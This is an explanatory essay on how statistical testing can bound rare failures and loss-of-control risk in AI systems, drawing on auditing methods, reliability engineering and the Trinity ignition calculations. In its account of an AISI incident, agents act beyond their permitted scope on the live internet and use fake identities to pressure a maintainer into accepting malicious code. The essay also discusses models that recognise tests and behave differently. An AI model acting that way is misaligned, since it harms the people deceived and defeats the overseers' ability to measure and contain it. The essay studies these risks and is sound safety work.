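Auditors of AI systems usually look for problems by choosing each case based on the last answer, rather than drawing cases from a fixed set of conditions. They often examine only 10 to 50 cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out which conclusions such an audit can support.

In this audit, a failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a set limit. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses at once. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor's is that the auditor's strategy for choosing cases will find one within a budget of *m* cases and then choose cases only from failing groups. The auditor has found a failure if the evidence rejects the model's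 hypothesis, and the system passes if the evidence rejects the auditor's.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process. Suppose the model's hypothesis is that the system answers at least 85% of questions correctly in every group, and the auditor bets that it gets only 60% right in one of them. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence against the model's hypothesis by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis to at most 5%, the auditor rejects it only when the evidence reaches 20, so four wrong answers in a row are enough. The auditor can switch to a different group at any time, because if the model's hypothesis is true, the evidence against it doesn't grow on average in any group.

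If an audit finds a failure, the system has a failure mode, whatever strategy the auditor used, but a pass shows only that this auditor, with this strategy, did not find one. Concluding that the system has no failure mode requires a condition that Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency, which means that if a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices must eventually settle on groups where the system fails. They prove that under this condition the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. Some strategies meet the condition in theory, such as sampling at random and training a second model to predict where the system does badly, but the choices may still take longer to settle than any audit a developer would pay for.

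Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the budget of *m* cases is used up, because the remaining cases might still reveal a problem. A failure can end the audit after a handful of cases, but whoever sets *m* also sets the minimum number of cases needed for a pass.

For their first experiment, they took 448 graduate-level science questions and assigned the answers artificially, so they knew where the failures were. In the version with the largest failure, accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in the other subjects. They ran each audit 100 times, with up to 250 questions per run. Their automated auditor retrained itself after every answer to predict where the system was weak. It worked best with an e-process that kept re-estimating the failure rate and spread its bets over many possible starting points, because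 an auditor usually needs some time to find the weak area. An auditor given the failure's location in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions.

Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed beforehand were much worse at finding failures and often passed systems that had them. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes are mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but that people could mistake them for evidence of robustness. When there was no failure to find, stronger auditors needed more questions to declare a pass, so a developer that wants a quick pass has a reason to hire a weak auditor.

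The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the limit of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on these weak categories without being given a list of them.

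These conditions are realistic for ordinary software quality but far too lenient for loss of control. A system can fail one answer in seven and still meet an 85% limit. A flaw that appears in one use in 10,000 is also far too rare to count as a failure mode when the minimum share is 5%. Auditors can lower the minimum, but they then need a larger budget to find the rarer failure modes. The method also assumes that the system's answers to a given question follow a fixed pattern, which would be false of a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

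### A new system at every checkpoint

A drug's composition stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI system changes as its developer scales it. The results of 752 clean trials at one checkpoint therefore apply only to that checkpoint.

Sequential tests can cope with some change. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for deciding when to stop testing a finished system. After each session, the developer uses the rule to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, and stops testing when that limit is low enough. On recorded sessions of coding agents, the limit fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

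The probability in question can only fall during the test, because each newly discovered kind of failure leaves fewer to discover. The rule depends on this, since it makes an upper limit on the probability's past values an upper limit on its future values too. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily between trials, because past trials would provide no information about the next one. Scaling is closer to this case, because a larger system may have kinds of failure that the smaller one lacked, and its failure rate isn't guaranteed to be lower.

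Engineers who replace one program with another face a milder version of the problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how an assessor can use the old program's record to support claims about the new one if there is evidence that the new one is "no worse". In AI scaling, whether the new system is worse is the question in dispute. Suppose that tests have reduced the probability that the current system is unsafe to 0.1%, and that a scaling step has a 5% chance of making a safe system unsafe. The next system then starts with a probability of about 5.1% of being unsafe, almost all of it from the risk added by scaling, which the old tests did not measure. To get back to 0.1%, the developer needs about 440 clean trials with the new system.

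Multiplying the e-processes from successive checkpoints to save trials would be a mistake. Multiplication is correct for separate batches of evidence against the same hypothesis, but "system 3 is unsafe" and "system 4 is unsafe" are different hypotheses. The product is evidence against the claim that all the systems are unsafe, so a large value would show only that at least one of them was safe, possibly the oldest and weakest.

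Repetition also raises the chance of error. If a developer tests ten unsafe systems, one after another, with a false-go rate of 5% each time, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the false-go rate is 0.1%, a developer that tests ten unsafe systems has about a 1% chance of wrongly continuing at least once. False stops accumulate in the same way. If the false-stop rate is 10%, a developer that tests ten safe systems has a 65% chance of having to stop at least once.

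After a stop, the developer will probably change something and test again. If the false-go rate is 5% and the changes do not improve safety, an unsafe design will take 20 attempts on average to pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because each retraining looks like a reasonable response to a failed test. Retraining may also prevent the particular incidents that the test found without removing their cause.

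*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) analyses a similar problem with the settings that engineers adjust after training, such as the threshold of a safety filter. An engineer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best measured result may have chosen a setting that was only lucky. The paper presents a method that tests every candidate against the null hypothesis that it is unreliable and controls the error rate across the whole set. A developer that retrains a model until it passes is also choosing from a set of candidates, but it creates them one at a time and may forget to count the rejected ones.

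Regulators of medical software have met a slower form of the problem, which researchers call bio-creep. A company repeatedly updates an approved algorithm, and performance gradually declines as errors add up, even though each update passes a test. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), this happened regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series of updates. Policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. The successor study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that such control requires data from one unchanging source over the entire period. Developers of general AI systems cannot count on such data, because each new capability changes how people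 use the system.

### Budgets, alarms and advance registration

The accumulation of false goes is the easiest of these problems to fix. The developer sets one false-go rate for the whole programme and divides it among the checkpoints. If it does not know how many checkpoints there will be, it can give half the total to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The shares never add up to more than the total, so the chance of one or more false goes stays within that total, whether or not the tests are independent. For a total of 0.1% and the incident rates in the example, the requirements are as follows.

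| Test | Share of the false-go rate | Clean trials needed for a go |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05% | 840 |
| 2nd | 0.025% | 917 |
| 5th | 0.003% | 1,147 |
| 10th | 0.0001% | 1,530 |

Each further test requires only about 77 more clean trials than the one before, because each clean trial multiplies the strength of the evidence. The tenth test needs about twice as many trials as a single test with the full 0.1%, although its permitted error rate is roughly a thousandth as large. This favours small scaling steps. A developer that takes ten modest steps instead of one large step has to run more tests, but it can argue more convincingly that each system resembles the last. The error budget has to cover every attempt, including retrained versions that the developer discarded, or it no longer limits the programme's overall error rate.

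Change-point detection helps with a different problem, which is that a system may change at an unknown moment during a long training run or after its release. The statistician E. S. Page published the classic method in 1954. The tester keeps a running score that can never fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

With the rates in the example, xₜ is +2.30 after an incident and −0.009 after a clean trial. While the system stays safe, the score keeps returning to zero, so a long clean record cannot hide a later change. If the alarm is set at 4, two incidents will trigger it when no more than 66 clean trials separate them. If the incident rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the alarm should sound within a few hundred trials. The drawback is a false alarm on the order of once in 10,000 trials.

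An alarm of this sort can only sound after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for incidents that people can contain, because the developer can then stop before anything worse happens. The alarm gives no protection if a stronger system's first serious failure is irreversible. When a developer moves to a new system, it already knows when the change happens and needs a fresh test to find out whether the new system is worse. The alarm is more useful between such tests.

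Retraining a system until it passes is harder to prevent with statistics alone, because the calculation depends on an honest count of attempts. Developers can make the count checkable by registering their plan beforehand, as many scientists now do. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of standard articles, but in only 44% of those that journals had accepted based on the plan, before the results were known. Riskier hypotheses in the registered studies may explain some of the gap, but it is so large that selective analysis and publication probably explain much of it.

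A useful registration for a training programme would state what counts as an incident, how testers choose the trials, the thresholds for continuing and stopping, how the error budget is divided, and what the developer may do after a stop. If the developer may retrain and test again, the plan should count the new test against the same error budget and require fresh test cases, because the developer could have trained on the old ones. An independent board that holds the plan and receives each result when the developer does could then check that the final report gives the correct number of tests.

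## What testing can show about rare failures

A developer that registers its plan and reports every test still has to work out how low a failure rate its trials can establish. Premise 3 requires tests to show how a system behaves when failure would matter, and a developer is unlikely to want to continue unless such failures are very rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

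(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials. Statisticians call the rule behind this estimate the rule of three.

| Upper limit on failures per trial | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 trials a day |
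|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years |

If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. For the same limit with no failures, 99.9% confidence takes about 2.3 times as many trials as 95%, but a limit a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many.

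These limits apply to the probability of failure in a single trial. At a failure rate of one in a million per task, a released system that carries out ten million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers reached this problem in the early 1990s, with programs that help to fly aircraft and shut down reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

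t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer would have to watch it for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a program can reach a stronger conclusion, but the test then contributes little to it. In one example, someone tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of lasting a million hours. They essentially have to believe in those odds before the test begins.

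A developer's record can supply only part of the missing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has met its reliability target in all n of its previous uses. For an observer who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a company had safely trained ten AI systems, the chance that the eleventh was unsafe would still be one in twelve, or about 8%. The formula assumes that every project is equally difficult, so it understates the risk for a company whose eleventh system is much more capable than its first.

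Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure is very little data for estimating a rate.

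Engineers can try to shorten the wait by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the trend of improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data on six programs. For one, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can say in advance how serious it will be.

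Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, and a century of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard for every team. Several AI monitors might fail together for the same reason, like the overseers in nested oversight.

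The lowest failure probability that tests can establish is not permanently fixed. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them. They write that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong could be trusted.

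AI developers are in the same position. They can feasibly ask a chatbot three million short questions, but three million four-hour tasks would take 1,000 copies of an agent about 16 months, by which time the developer would probably have a newer system.

### Counting miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

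Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the estimate requires observing about 96 deaths.

The time this testing takes depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and, by the same arithmetic, the 275 million in about five months. But deploying that many cars would be a commercial launch, and if they were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die while the manufacturer measured the rate.

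Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends asking how much the driving adds to a manufacturer's existing confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. This is a more realistic use of the test miles. For an AI developer, though, a claim that failure is very unlikely would then have to rest mainly on an understanding of the system, with tests as a check on that understanding.

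### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

Testers learn more from a trial if they record how close the system came to failing, not just whether it failed. Several research teams have used this information to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with three very small models. Their rare events were single tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one example by chance.

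In importance sampling, a tester favors inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for how rarely those inputs occur in ordinary use. Suppose one in a million ordinary inputs is of a certain kind, and the model fails on 10% of that kind. The tester can measure the 10% by using only such inputs, then multiply it by one in a million to get a failure rate of one in ten million. This works only if the tester finds inputs that cause the failure.

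The other kind, activation extrapolation, does not need an example. The tester records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often the activity should reach the region that produces the rare output. Both kinds beat random sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling tended to be the more accurate of the two.

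*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, points out that for the rarest outputs, a search for inputs often finds nothing and gives an estimate of exactly zero, which a developer could easily mistake for safety. Its method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tester can rank internal states by how close they are to producing the output, a one-in-a-billion event becomes nine successive events, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method discards the states furthest from producing the output, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The estimate is still only as accurate as the fitted description of the model's usual internal states.

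Parulekar and Liu compared this method with the best earlier form of activation extrapolation, again on small models. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was better on two of the three models and about level on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer that considers a false go much worse than a false stop might reasonably prefer the older method. It should expect more false stops, and before adding a safety margin it should take into account that the estimate already contains one.

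In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Anthropic, studied full-size commercial models. (This Jones is not the economist who modeled extinction risk.) They asked how a tester who can try only a few hundred requests could estimate how bad the worst response would be among many thousands. For each request, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even for a request that the model refuses almost every time.

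Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values in the sample. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds. The tester has measured the first two rows and calculates the others.

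| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

In the main experiment, the researchers generated requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

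Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to loss of control. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as orders to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. They acknowledge that a model's choice of answer may not match what it does in a more open situation.

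These forecasts would help a developer find problems before release, but a go/no-go rule needs more accuracy. If the bound were one in 10,000 and the forecast were one in 100,000, an error of a factor of 50 could put the true figure at one in 2,000. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled. They drew both sets from the same source, but real users may ask for things that no tester thought of.

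### When trials differ from real use

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. For example, Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. Three million trials without a failure therefore support a failure-rate limit of one in a million only for the kinds of tasks, tools and users that the tester included.

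Some failures cannot happen in a test, however many trials are run. An agent without a network connection cannot copy itself to an outside server, so its clean record is no evidence of what it would do with a connection. A system may also pass any number of trials because it lacks the skill to escape, and scaling could give it that skill.

Premise 3 requires trials that resemble the dangerous situation, but the more realistic a trial is, the less safe it is to run, because a failure may do real harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, gave agents realistic opportunities by letting them use the open internet during tests of their hacking ability. In July 2026 some of the agents took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that its staff had judged the risk of internet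 access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A system may also act differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of its trials and never fails in those, but fails with probability q whenever it thinks the situation is real. After n clean trials, the 95% limit is on (1 − r) × q, so the limit on q is

q ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

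If the system recognises 99% of its trials, only 30,000 of three million clean trials count, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no limit. The tester also has to know r, and a system able to recognise tests might not reveal that it does.

Recognising a test can also bias results in the other direction, because an agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would not do if it thought its actions were real. AISI reviewed the records of all 122 runs of its July test and found 10 (8.2%) in which an agent acted beyond its permitted scope on the live internet. It could not establish when those agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. The 8.2% is therefore the rate observed under test, and how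 it relates to the rate among agents that know they are acting in the real world is unknown.

### What precursor incidents add

A precursor incident is a real event that completes only part of the path to a catastrophe. Such events are more common than the catastrophe, so people can count them. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, comparing self-driving cars with human drivers takes a few million miles of driving for injuries but hundreds of millions for deaths. To estimate deaths from injuries, an analyst needs to know what share of injuries are fatal. Road statistics provide that share, but the corresponding share for AI incidents is unknown.

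AISI's report is unusually useful because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. California's attorney general cites some 80 incidents, but nobody can calculate a rate from that figure without knowing how many runs had no incident. More incidents could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that companies use them more, or that people have become better at noticing problems.

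The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards against misuse, as it normally did for such tests. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in the 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

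Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. If the true rate were below 4%, the chance of seeing ten or more such runs would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above 15%, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would also be less than 2.5%. The 8.2% is an average across models, and their rates differ widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
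|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

These intervals assume the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent runs, three of them bad, the interval would be about 2% to 20%.

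The conditions were also unusual. AISI had not told the agents to avoid the internet or to refrain from deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Ordinary customers could not have used these models in this configuration. The 8.2% should therefore not be applied to everyday use, where the rate is probably much lower. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

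Even under those conditions, several further things would have had to happen before people lost control.

| Step towards losing control | What happened in AISI's runs |
|---|---|
| An agent takes unsanctioned action on the real internet | This happened in 10 of 122 runs |
| The action gains it lasting access to outside systems or resources | The most serious attempts failed, though some actions had limited effects |
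| It runs somewhere that its operators cannot switch off | No agent tried to break out of the test environment |
| People fail to notice it or to stop it | Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert |
| People have no clear path to regaining control | This did not arise |

The runs provide a rate for the first step and very little information about the others. Staff ended the ten bad runs in a single response to a single alert, which is closer to one success at containment than to ten. After one success, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failing to contain the next bad run is 95%. If the runs counted as ten separate successes, the limit would be 26%. Multiplying 8.2% by a guess for each remaining step would give a result that depended mostly on the guesses.

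The behaviour had already begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. General security monitoring raised the alert, as AISI had no system watching the test as it ran. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. A more capable agent might have written more convincing messages or avoided the traffic that set off the alert.

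The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the same month got further, gaining access to a real company's servers, but people ended that incident too. After these two cases, it is hard to argue that current agents never attempt the early steps, and a developer who relied on that argument should raise their estimate. The cases are much weaker evidence that people will always be able to complete the recovery. In both, people could still find the agents and switch them off, which may no longer be true of the later system that the rule's probability concerns.

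## Catastrophe odds calculated before the Trinity test and particle colliders

Testing alone cannot establish very low probabilities, so a developer with a strict bound has to rely partly on theory. Physicists have at least twice used theory to rule out the destruction of the world, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. They understood most of the physics involved, which makes these favourable cases for premise 4, the requirement that the chance of a mistaken calculation be small compared with the bound. If the premise is doubtful even in these cases, it will be more doubtful for AI.

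### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, the physicist who led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project. Bethe recalled that in 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb heated some air enough for fusion, and the fusion heated the air around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this "terrible possibility" to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether the nuclei could fuse, and found fusion "incredibly unlikely".

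Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. The surviving version is report LA-602, which he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. For each temperature, they compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

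Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. They then divided the energy lost by the energy gained to get what they called a safety factor. According to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this factor was roughly 1,000 at about 11 billion degrees. It shrank as the temperature rose, and at a little over 110 billion degrees it was only about 1.6, which the physicists called disquieting.

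They had two reasons for thinking that 1.6 was enough. The first was that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from each fusion would escape a small volume of air before heating it, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. This would take the energy from completely splitting more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all of that energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% to do so. The Trinity bomb split roughly one kilogram, too little by a factor of about 100 million. A different nitrogen reaction, whose products stop sooner, would need a sphere with a radius of only about 7 metres. That reduces the shortfall to a factor of a few hundred thousand, but the reaction also releases less energy.

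The other reason was that radiation escaping a large volume of hot air would collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy. Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.

It is uncertain how much of this anyone had worked out before July 1945. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a remark by its then director, Jason Matheny, that physicists showed ignition to be impossible only after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10%. But Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and that Fermi took bets on it as a joke to relieve the tension. Teller's letter to Fermi in October 1945 suggests something in between. Teller thought the risks had been greater at Trinity than they would be for a later hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating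 further from known facts. They probably had a calculation before the test, but a weaker one than the report of 1946.

### From a safety factor to a probability

LA-602 gives a margin of safety but no probability of ignition. A safety factor of 1,000 means the energy losses are 1,000 times the energy gains if the assumptions are right. To turn this into a probability, someone would have to estimate how wrong the assumptions might be.

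Suppose the best estimate of the safety factor is 1,000 and the error in its logarithm follows a bell curve. Ignition is possible only if the true factor is below 1, and the probability of that depends on the error's standard deviation.

| Typical error in the safety factor | Probability that gains exceed losses |
|---|---|
| A factor of 4.0 | 0.3 in a million |
| A factor of 4.6 | 3 in a million |
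| A factor of 5.6 | 32 in a million |
| A factor of 10 | 1,350 in a million |

These error sizes are invented, and the three physicists gave none. Any of them is defensible for a reaction that nobody had measured, yet the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of more than 4,000. The bell curve is also a guess. It ignores the deliberate exaggeration of the danger, which makes ignition less likely than the curve implies, and any process the physicists had not thought of, which makes it more likely.

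On their last page, they acknowledge a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they recommend more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The summary at the front of the report calls a chain reaction in air "impossible".

Nuclear physicists of that period made serious mistakes about related questions. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 his group thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but later found that this was very difficult. That mistake overstated the danger, but in 1954 American physicists underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed that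 this assumption was wrong. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Later evidence greatly strengthened the case that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1975 the US government asked Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, to look at the question again. The director's letter in reply, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), reports that experimenters had by then measured the reaction between nitrogen nuclei at energies near the point where the nuclei touch, and that its rate fell at lower energies as theory predicted. Livermore staff also simulated a 375-megaton explosion, with fusion rates set far above realistic ones. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a second simulation, they gave the sea more than 100 times its real concentration of deuterium, and fusion added 0.006%.

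Batzel's letter also contains an argument that hardly depends on simulation. Some stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years to fuse it. If nitrogen fused far more readily than physicists believed, astronomers should have seen the effects, but they never have.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, calculated instead what it would take for a bomb to set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the oceans. The water would need about 20 times its actual share of deuterium, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. These figures are more informative than a simple assurance of safety because a critic can see how far actual conditions are from dangerous ones.

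### The number credited to Compton

The Compton constant takes its name from a figure in an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. According to the passage that Yiu quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", but the calculated chance was "slightly less", so the project continued.

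Later writers give other figures.

| Account | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, as quoted by Yiu | 3 in a million | The limit, with the result slightly below it |
| Horgan | 1 in 3 million | The result was slightly below this |
| The Guardian | 1 in 3 million | The result was slightly below this |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | The result was below this |

The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest. Somebody probably turned "three in one million" into "one in three million", and the figure in Engels and colleagues' paper is ten times Buck's, which looks like an exponent error. If the number came from a published calculation, readers could have looked it up, and neither mistake would have lasted long. LA-602 contains no such number, and its method could not have produced one without a further judgement about errors.

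In Compton's own version, the condition was a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, according to Salisbury CND (2025), a British anti-nuclear group that cites the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. That amounts to requiring a proof, or something close to one, and sets no numerical limit. According to Horgan, Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. People remember Compton for deciding on the basis of a calculated probability, but the calculations by Bethe and Konopinski gave none, and Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither.

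Bethe went further and denied that any probability was appropriate. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, had revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975 as a reason for alarm. Bethe replied in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". This is true in the sense that the laws of physics either allow ignition or they don't. But a probability can also express a degree of belief, which depends on what people know, and the physicists of 1942 did not know those laws completely. Bethe's own phrase for what he found in 1942, "incredibly unlikely", expresses a degree of belief. His confidence in 1976 drew on thirty more years of evidence than anyone deciding about Trinity had.

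Even if the story were true, it would be a poor example for AI developers. A calculated probability just under a limit of three in a million would be suspect, because a different assumption about errors could easily have put it over the limit.

### What cosmic rays say about colliders

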